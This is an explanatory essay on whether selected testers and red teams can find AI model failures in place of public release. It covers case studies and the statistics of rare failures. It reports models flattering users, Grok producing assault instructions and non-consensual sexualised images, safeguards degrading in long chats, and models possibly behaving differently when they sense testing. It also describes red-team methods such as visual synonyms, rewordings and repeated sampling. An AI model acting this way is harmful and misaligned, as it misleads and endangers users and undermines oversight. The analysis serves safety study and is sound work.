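# Can trusted testers and external red teams replace public release as a way of finding AI failures?

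## What are the ways of finding an AI model's failures, and what would it mean for one to replace another?

AI developers find their models' failures partly by testing before release, alone or with selected outsiders, and partly by watching what happens once the public uses the models. A failure can be almost anything the developer didn't intend and would want to fix, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer, working instructions for a weapon, or an agent deleting files nobody asked it to touch. Public use exposes far more people to these failures than testing does, and some of them are harmed, so it matters whether selected testers could find the failures instead.

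The question arises whenever a developer must decide who may use a strong new model. It can keep the model for its own staff, share it with organisations it trusts, open a waitlist, or release it to everyone. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*, treated the model's June 2026 preview as a case of this decision, with open questions about the government's involvement and about who gets powerful models first. Anthropic also started Claude Mythos Preview with vetted partners, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon.

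### From training to the public

A chat model begins as a network trained to predict text. Its developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, then builds a product around it, with an interface, monitoring, and often a safeguard classifier. The classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. An agent is a similar model that has tools, such as the ability to run code or send messages, and permission to take many steps on its own. Failures can come from the model or from what surrounds it, so a model that behaves well when tested without tools may still misbehave once it has a browser.

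OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's path to release into three stages: research, where the company contains the model in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, where staff use it under close monitoring; and external deployment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous area can't be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* assigned the "Critical" level to a model for the first time, on the ground that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in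 many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Along the path, a developer has eight channels through which to discover failures.

| Channel | Who uses the model | What they are after | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The developer's own staff, with automated tests they write | Failures the developer already suspects, plus whatever turns up in daily work | What the developer allows |
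| External red team | People outside the developer who deliberately try to make the model fail | Failures in the areas they know | What their contract allows |
| Trusted testers | People or organisations the developer selects to use the model before broad release | Often their own work, with failures as a by-product | Usually little before launch |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders whom the developer pays for each qualifying failure they report | Money, within the programme's definition of a failure | What the programme's rules allow |
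| Public red-teaming event | Many people attacking a model under set rules, in an open contest or exercise | Prizes, standing, curiosity | Often a good deal, through the organisers |
| Opt-in preview | People who sign up for early access, often through a waitlist | Having the new thing first | Usually anything |
| A/B test | Randomly chosen users, while the rest keep the old version | Whatever they normally do | Anything, though few know they are in one |
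| Broad release | The general public, by default or on request, without vetting | Everything people want, crime included | Anything |

"Limited access" covers any arrangement in which only chosen, invited or self-enrolled people can use a model. A/B tests fit this definition awkwardly because their users are ordinary members of the public who didn't volunteer. The other categories also overlap. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) counts bounties and public challenges as places where red teaming happens, and an organisation can be a trusted tester one month and a red team the next.

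### Where the channels differ

Public release exposes a model to more interactions than testing does, and also to a wider variety of users. A thousand engineers at one company can send a model a million requests without finding out how it responds to a frightened teenager or a farmer writing in Amharic. Developers can recruit varied testers, and Ahmad and colleagues list profession, education, age, gender, location and language among the characteristics to vary. But someone still has to decide what the testers should examine. OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, but focused more on misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Internal teams generally make those first choices, and although outside experts can widen them, a failure in an area to which nobody thought to assign testers is likely to go unnoticed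 until the public uses the model.

Length of use matters because some failures take time to develop. A person may rely on a chatbot for months before it harms them, and an agent may work properly for an hour but fail on the second day. Motive matters because it affects which failures people encounter and which they report. A red teamer wants the model to fail and records how it does. An ordinary user wants a correct answer and may not notice a wrong one. A fraudster who finds a weakness has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

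Selected testers can get deeper access to a model than the public can. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access, from early versions without safeguards to the finished product after launch. Early versions reveal what a model can do before developers train it to refuse requests, though the findings may be obsolete by release. Only the finished product fully represents the safeguards in force, including how the developer detects and responds to abuse, but testing it provides insight only after users have had the model. In practice, developers combine these kinds of access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for example, OpenAI reported giving outside assessors both early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and final launch candidates of its o3 model.

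Third parties have mostly tested models before deployment and through external interfaces, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI wants assessors to have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the work's conditions and limits publicly as essential. Transluce's pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts six weeks and covers the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. In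 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Freedom to publish matters as well as access, because a developer can ignore a private finding, but a user who posts a screenshot can force a correction within hours.

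### The case for learning from release

OpenAI has argued for years that it learns things from people's use of its models that it cannot learn from testing. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) drew on almost two years of offering GPT-3, an early language model, through an API, which lets outside developers build a model into their own software. The company had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation. It then caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long articles. But a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger.

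A year later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) made the general claim that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." OpenAI had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it and still did not expect to predict every use or abuse. It chose to release systems gradually to a widening group and correct them along the way, which it calls iterative deployment. In a well-known later case, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed the company's checks but flattered users after its release.

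OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, argues that the right approach to safety depends on how AI arrives. If it arrives in one sudden jump, developers get no useful practice and should treat each system with outsized caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first held back GPT-2. If it arrives as a series of steadily more useful systems, developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one, and society also gets time to adapt. That time to adapt is a real benefit, but it isn't a way of finding failures, and no testing programme could provide it.

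Much of this evidence comes from limited access. OpenAI kept a waitlist for the API until shortly before the 2022 essay, started GPT-3 as a private beta, and reviewed what customers meant to build. The lesson about output length came from a pilot with a small number of customers, though some of those customers' products did reach the public. Access was even narrower in the most recent example. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its own staff monitored use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, improved the training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment, but it did not need anyone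 outside the company to use the model to find these failures.

So OpenAI's evidence is strong for comparing real use with prepared tests. It is much weaker on whether use by millions finds failures that use by a small, screened group would miss, which is the comparison a case for public release needs.

### The case for selected testers

The opposing view is that well-chosen testers can find the failures that matter without exposing the public to them. Ahmad and colleagues report, for example, that red teamers caught GPT-4o's speech mode unintentionally imitating the user's voice. Others got past DALL-E's filters against sexual images with "visual synonyms", requests for innocent things that look like forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before deployment. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also supported outside teams who apply their own methods to early versions of its models. For GPT-5,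 these teams tested subjects including deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory work, where an ordinary user often couldn't tell that a dangerous answer was correct.

Designed tests can also put a model in situations that seldom arise in daily life. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's reasoning that simulated high-stakes scenarios are likely to catch behaviour that is less likely to appear in ordinary pre-deployment testing with real users. This reasoning supports running such scenarios, but it is only indirect evidence of what a launch would add, because Anthropic was comparing two kinds of testing before launch.

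Another argument is that public release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo, which does embedded evaluation and so has a stake in the conclusion, is equally critical of the usual form of limited access, in which outsiders get the final version shortly before release. It also raises the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. That problem is an argument against testers as well as for them, since only real users make requests that are never staged.

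The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general use, and says it might then limit them to trusted users or release only tools the AI has developed. The disagreement is about how far lessons from today's systems will apply to later ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz objected that the statement assumes "Economic Normal", a world in which property, savings and basic rights work roughly as they do now. If that assumption is wrong, developers who rely on learning from failures and correcting them could face one that leaves nobody able to correct it.

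This became a dispute about existing models in November 2026, when the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources were anonymous, the debates were unresolved, and neither company announced such a policy. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the article supports this by reporting that unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

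### What replacement would mean

If a developer holds a model back, a natural way to measure what it has lost is the share recovered, which is the fraction of the failures broad release would reveal that limited access finds first. If *B* is the set of failures that release would reveal within some period, and *L* is the set that limited access finds before then, the share recovered is |*L* ∩ *B*| / |*B*|. Suppose release would reveal 40 failures in six months, and testers find 50, of which 30 are among the 40. The share recovered is then 75%. The testers' other 20 finds don't raise it, even if one of them is a route to a weapon that no ordinary user would have found, so it measures how well testing replaces release, not the full value of testing.

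A plain count also gives a clumsy refusal the same weight as a death. Weighting failures by severity can greatly change the share recovered. If the 30 recovered failures each have a weight of 1 and the 10 missed ones each have a weight of 9, the share falls from 75% to 25% (30/120).

Nobody ever sees all of *B*, the denominator. If a developer fixes a failure before launch, the public can no longer reveal it, and a developer that never launches sees none of *B*. Any estimate therefore has to combine the failures that surfaced after a release with a judgement about which failures found by testers would also have come up in public use.

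Two other measures matter besides the share: the delay before discovery and the harm done before the failure is fixed. The delay runs from the model's first use in a given channel to when the developer learns of the failure. The harm is roughly the failure rate (the fraction of interactions in which the failure occurs) multiplied by interactions per day, days until a fix, and average harm per occurrence.

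Finding failures quickly can conflict with limiting how many people they affect. For example, if a failure occurs once in 100,000 interactions, a public product with 10 million interactions a day produces it 100 times daily. If the developer needs five days to notice and fix it, 500 people will have encountered it. A preview with 10,000 interactions a day produces the same failure only about once every ten days, so discovery takes longer, but only one person is affected if that person recognises the failure and reports it. If the failure is a rude answer, 500 occurrences may be acceptable for the sake of finding it sooner. If it is help with a working pathogen, even one occurrence is too many, and the preview is acceptable only if the developer had good reason to trust the person who encounters it.

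## Which failures passed testing and surfaced only after release?

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a failure that passed a developer's tests and reached the public. OpenAI published two accounts of it, and journalists later interviewed people who had worked on the update, so we can trace how the fault got through each check that might have stopped it. Other famous cases are less clear, and some have little to do with the limits of testing.

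### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one candidate model. The candidate first learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, it answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the result, so the final behaviour depends on how they are weighted.

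For the April candidate, OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the facts. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings could reward sycophancy.

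OpenAI had four kinds of check before a launch:

- Offline evaluations run the model on prepared questions about maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly cover direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but more to follow progress than to block a launch. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products.
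- In spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff spend a long time talking to the model. Some of them said it "felt" slightly off.
- An A/B test gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

No check specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The investigation reports that a candidate known internally as HH beat several other finalists in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

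The two accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. If they are right, the testers had identified the failure, whereas OpenAI's account suggests only a vague unease that was easy to discount. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results than to the testers' concerns.

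The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained right away. ChatGPT told one user, who was mocking it, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Another posted a screenshot in which it appeared to be proud of them for coming off their medication (Live Science, *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*). By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The first fix came roughly three days after launch, in a product that 500 million people used each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

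OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Altman himself complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The public noticed the jump from GG to HH within a weekend, but GG had already been in use for about a month without causing a comparable outcry. Users seem to be much better at noticing a sudden change in sycophancy than a steady level of it.

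OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, on qualitative evidence if necessary, and to add sycophancy tests and an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That seems right about this launch, but it's harder to assess as a general rule because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that then turns out fine.

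The A/B test weakens the case for relying on real users to find failures. It came as close to broad release as a test can get, and its results favoured the flattering version. More users wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was measuring their approval, and approval had already distorted the training. Broad release added people who could compare answers and complain about them in public.

### Gemini's images and Grok's posts

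Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024 and stopped it from producing pictures of people about three weeks later. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* describes how it had put people of colour into historical settings where they wouldn't normally be found. Users on social media accused it of anti-white bias. Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He said Google had tuned the product to avoid known problems with image generators, such as sexual images and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players. It had not accounted for requests where a range of people makes no sense. The model also became overcautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan promised "extensive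 testing" before the feature's return but did not describe the testing before its launch.

This failure showed up on a whole class of ordinary requests, so a handful of testers with an interest in history would probably have run into it within a day.

Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 had a more complicated origin. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies in public when people tag it on X, Musk's social network. In May it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and began publishing Grok's instructions, which let outsiders see later changes. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that by 6 July xAI had rewritten the instructions to say that Grok shouldn't shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler"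 and telling users how to break into a lawyer's house and assault him.

xAI gave a different proximate cause, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code in the system had pulled in an old set of instructions. They told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging, and in a thread full of extremists it matched the extremists. The two explanations are compatible, and xAI in fact removed the "politically incorrect" line as well.

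xAI noticed the posts the next morning and disabled Grok on X after 16 hours. It credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly, in a statement that Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes. It then deleted the instructions, reran the threads that had set Grok off, and added new pre-release processes, according to a copy of its statement on the site *Groks instructies*. What processes it had before is unclear. US lawmakers asked exactly that in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), along with whether testing had shown any signs of trouble.

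xAI released a new model, Grok 4, that same week. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI on two faults the company found after release. When users asked for the model's opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. When they asked its surname, it searched the web and could return the "MechaHitler" meme. Testers could have found the first fault at any time, but they could not have found the second before that week because it depended on a meme that earlier public use of Grok had created.

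### Grok's image edits

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could tag Grok under someone's photograph and have it "undress" the person. Estimates of the scale vary with the method and the dates. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

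The women in the pictures, other users and outside researchers reported the problem within days. An xAI employee answered one user's complaint on 1 January by saying the team was looking into tighter guardrails, according to Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. The company restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on the 14th, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The separate Grok app reportedly kept producing such images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users told it the subjects had not consented.

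People inside the companies already knew about most of this. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Safety staff at X had repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had been seeing "undress" requests since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. A post on X about the problem had drawn 27 million views in June. Yet in December xAI built the editing tools into X for anyone with an account. Its AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Musk said afterwards that he knew of no naked images of minors and that unexpected outputs could come from "adversarial hacking", which xAI would fix at once. But if Grok complied with about 90% of "undress"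 requests, users had little need to hack it.

Two regulators are examining whether X assessed the risks beforehand. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which was still open in October, covers whether X's risk assessments were adequate. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) partly concerns whether X reported on the risks of Grok's features before deploying them. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

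### Harm that builds up over months

All the failures so far show in a single answer, but some people came to harm over weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, encouraged their delusions or took the place of their friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. After the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Tests made of short exchanges will tend to miss this failure.

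Here too, it was mostly outsiders who noticed the problem. In March 2025 Altman and other executives received strange emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress. The main fix, a less validating default model called GPT-5, arrived in August, five months after the emails. Psychiatrists at Stanford who tested it with Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems but still unable to detect harmful patterns across a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

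But testing with limited access had found part of this. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating AI companions, used OpenAI's technology, and some of its users came to depend on their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger later said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In autumn 2024 OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This correlation may exist because lonely people use chatbots more, but it led the researchers to suggest prompting people to take breaks. Some colleagues thought the study too small and loosely designed, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea was set aside until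 months later, after reports of severe cases.

Such a study could detect a general drift among heavy users, but it would probably have missed the rare crises that eventually forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 981 people would include 0.7 such users on average.

### Sorting the cases by cause

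Most of these failures had more than one cause, so several appear twice below.

| Cause | Cases | What might have caught or stopped it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for it | Gemini's historical images; GPT-4o's flattery, in part | A few varied testers with no fixed script, or one more evaluation |
| It needed long use | Delusions, dependence and weakening safeguards in long chats | Following the same users for months |
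| It arose from parts combined | GPT-4o's reward signals; Grok's July posts; the surname search | Testing the finished system in realistic surroundings |
| Somebody saw it and was overruled | GPT-4o; Grok's image edits; the warnings about heavy use | Testers with the power to delay a launch |
| The developer did little testing | Grok's image edits; probably Grok's July posts | Ordinary testing |

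The bottom two rows aren't evidence against limited access. When staff have already described a failure and management ships the product anyway, better testers would only have produced another warning. The top row doesn't show that limited access is inherently inadequate either, because a small group could have found Gemini's problem if it had been allowed to explore freely.

Failures that emerge only after long use are hard to find before release, but the difficulty is how long testers have access rather than how many testers there are. A developer could follow a few thousand volunteers for a year, though it would have to delay the model by a year or accept that the findings concern an older one. It would also still see few of the rarest crises.

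Failures caused by a combination of conditions differ in how easily testers could have found them before release. OpenAI's testers had the finished GPT-4o candidate, and some of them sensed the fault. Grok's July posts required both the old instructions and hostile threads from X. xAI could recreate those conditions afterwards, when it knew which threads mattered. Beforehand it would have had to guess, but hostile threads on X would have been a reasonable guess. Only the surname search clearly required something that public use had to create first.

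### Why the list gives no detection rate

These cases can't show that pre-release testing works badly, or that it works well when managers listen, because developers seldom publish the failures they catch. Suppose six failures escape. If testing caught six others, it found half of all the failures; if it caught 594, it found 99%. The public record would look the same either way. The list includes some of the failures that testing missed and release revealed, but almost none of those that testing caught and release would have revealed, so it can't be used to estimate the share recovered.

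Failures caught in testing sometimes become public, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after alignment tests. But routine public reporting on testing is sparse. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it describes its safety testing for "big new launches" in public safety reports called system cards. It had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it. Nolan found no system card for Grok 4. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

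The best-known failures that passed testing are also a skewed sample, because they over-represent failures that are quick to recognise and funny or shocking to share, such as a Nazi joke posted publicly on X or a silly business plan that spreads as a screenshot. A small group of testers also has the best chance of finding failures like these. Users don't report wrong answers they believe, and a private conversation that goes on for three months may become known only through a lawsuit.

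Even the causes in the table depend on whose accounts are available. Reporters interviewed insiders at OpenAI and xAI and found people at both companies who had foreseen problems. The table puts Google's images in the first row based on Google's own explanation, but interviews with the people who tested Gemini might well show that they belong in another.

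## How many interactions does it take to see a rare failure?

If the 981 people in OpenAI and MIT's month-long study were typical ChatGPT users, the study had only about an even chance of including anyone with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI later estimated a rate of 0.07%, which makes the chance that no participant showed such signs 0.9993^981, or about 50%. For a 95% chance of including at least one person who did, the study would have needed about 4,300 participants.

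The same arithmetic applies to any failure that occurs at random. Let *p* be the failure rate and *n* the number of test interactions, each an independent draw from the same population. One interaction succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is almost exactly 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ, which depends only on *np*, the average number of failures in a test of that size. An average of one failure gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and an average of three gives 95%.

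Suppose a failure happens once in a million conversations. Then 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of containing it, and 3 million have a 95% chance. A service with 10 million conversations a day produces it about ten times daily. The table gives the chance of seeing each of three failures at least once: this one, a more common one and a rarer one.

| Conversations | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
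|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 million | almost 100% | 95% | 3% |
| 10 million (one day of the service) | almost 100% | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 300 million (30 days of the service) | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95% |

Someone still has to recognise the failure when it happens. If people report only a fraction *d* of the failures they meet, the rate of reported failures is *pd* rather than *p*. If one in 1,000 users who meet the one-in-a-million failure reports it, the service receives a report about once every 100 days, after about 1,000 occurrences. Testers who recognised the failure every time would learn as much from one conversation as the developer learns from 1,000 public ones. So for failures that users tend to miss, such as plausible wrong answers, the difference in volume overstates the advantage of public release.

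### What a clean test rules out

If *n* test conversations contain no failure, 3/*n* is roughly a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* conversations, equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. The result is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Ten thousand conversations without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day could still have up to 3,000 failures daily. To show that the service would average less than one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure, or three days of the service's traffic.

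Engineers of safety-critical software have faced this problem for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

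Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could shorten testing by recording how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs and then extrapolating. For one program they studied, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows so much because testing reveals the frequent bugs first, so each round of fixes leaves rarer ones behind. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

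Littlewood and Strigini also worked out that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a test period without failures, should give even odds that the next failure will arrive within another period of the same length. By this reasoning, after 10,000 test conversations without a failure, there are even odds of a failure in the next 10,000, which the service would handle in under a minute and a half, and the chance of a first day without a failure is about 0.1%.

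That is a pessimistic starting point, because developers know something about how often earlier models failed. But a developer that relies on this knowledge needs evidence that it carries over to the new model. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to conclude that a system will probably run for a million hours, after testing it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that conclusion before the test starts.

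A popular chatbot accumulates experience faster than an aircraft system does. A service with 2 billion queries a day reaches 10 billion in five days. Aircraft makers could not buy that much testing, and selected testers working by hand will not match it.

Automated testing can narrow the difference, but it creates another problem. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining limit was doubt about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. AI developers often use a second model as the oracle. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, then 3 million test conversations will produce about 3,000 false alarms along with three real examples of the one-in-a-million failure. Someone has to tell them apart,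 and if the second model misses the real failures, a clean result is no evidence that they are absent.

### Average rates and concentrated failures

All these figures are for conversations drawn at random from public use, but testers choose what to try. How much their choices help depends on how a failure is spread across prompts.

Suppose two products each fail in one in a million conversations. In the first, every conversation carries the same risk. In the second, one kind of prompt appears in one in 500,000 conversations and fails half the time, while everything else is safe. With random sampling, it takes about 3 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure in either product. A tester who guesses the dangerous kind of prompt in the second product needs two tries on average to see a failure, and has a 97% chance of seeing one within five. Guessing doesn't help with the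 first product, because no prompt is worse than another.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful questions and used another model, Grok-3, to produce 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each. They estimated how often several small open models would give a harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk was about one in 8 million when the question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when it asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". The second wording was the worst of the 25, so it isn't typical, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common. A developer who tested only the original wording would conclude that the model almost always refused.

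Angell and colleagues also found that repeating the same question exposes failures that a single try misses. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When the researchers let its answers vary and sampled 10,000 per question, 74% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so the two models would have looked equally safe in a test with one answer per question. Olmo-3-7B was the most cautious of the five models tested and went from 0.3% to 18%. These models lacked the safeguard classifiers that commercial products often have, so the percentages don't carry over to those products.

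Repetition matters most when someone is trying to cause the failure. An ordinary person who gets a refusal will usually give up or ask something else, but a person looking for dangerous instructions can send the same prompt 30,000 times. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, that gives them a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Their chance of success depends on the failure rate of the best prompt they can find and the number of attempts the developer allows, not on the average failure rate across public traffic.

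### Measuring a rare answer without waiting for it

Even after a tester finds a suspicious prompt, measuring how often it produces a harmful answer can take many thousands of answers. Importance sampling reduces that number. The tester samples from a substitute model that often produces the rare harmful answer. To correct for the substitution, the tester weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the substitute.

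Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and a less safe substitute gives one once in ten. In the simplest case, every harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the substitute, so each gets a weight of 1/1,000. A sample of 500 answers from the substitute would contain about 50 harmful ones. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. The original model would probably produce no harmful answers in 500 tries.

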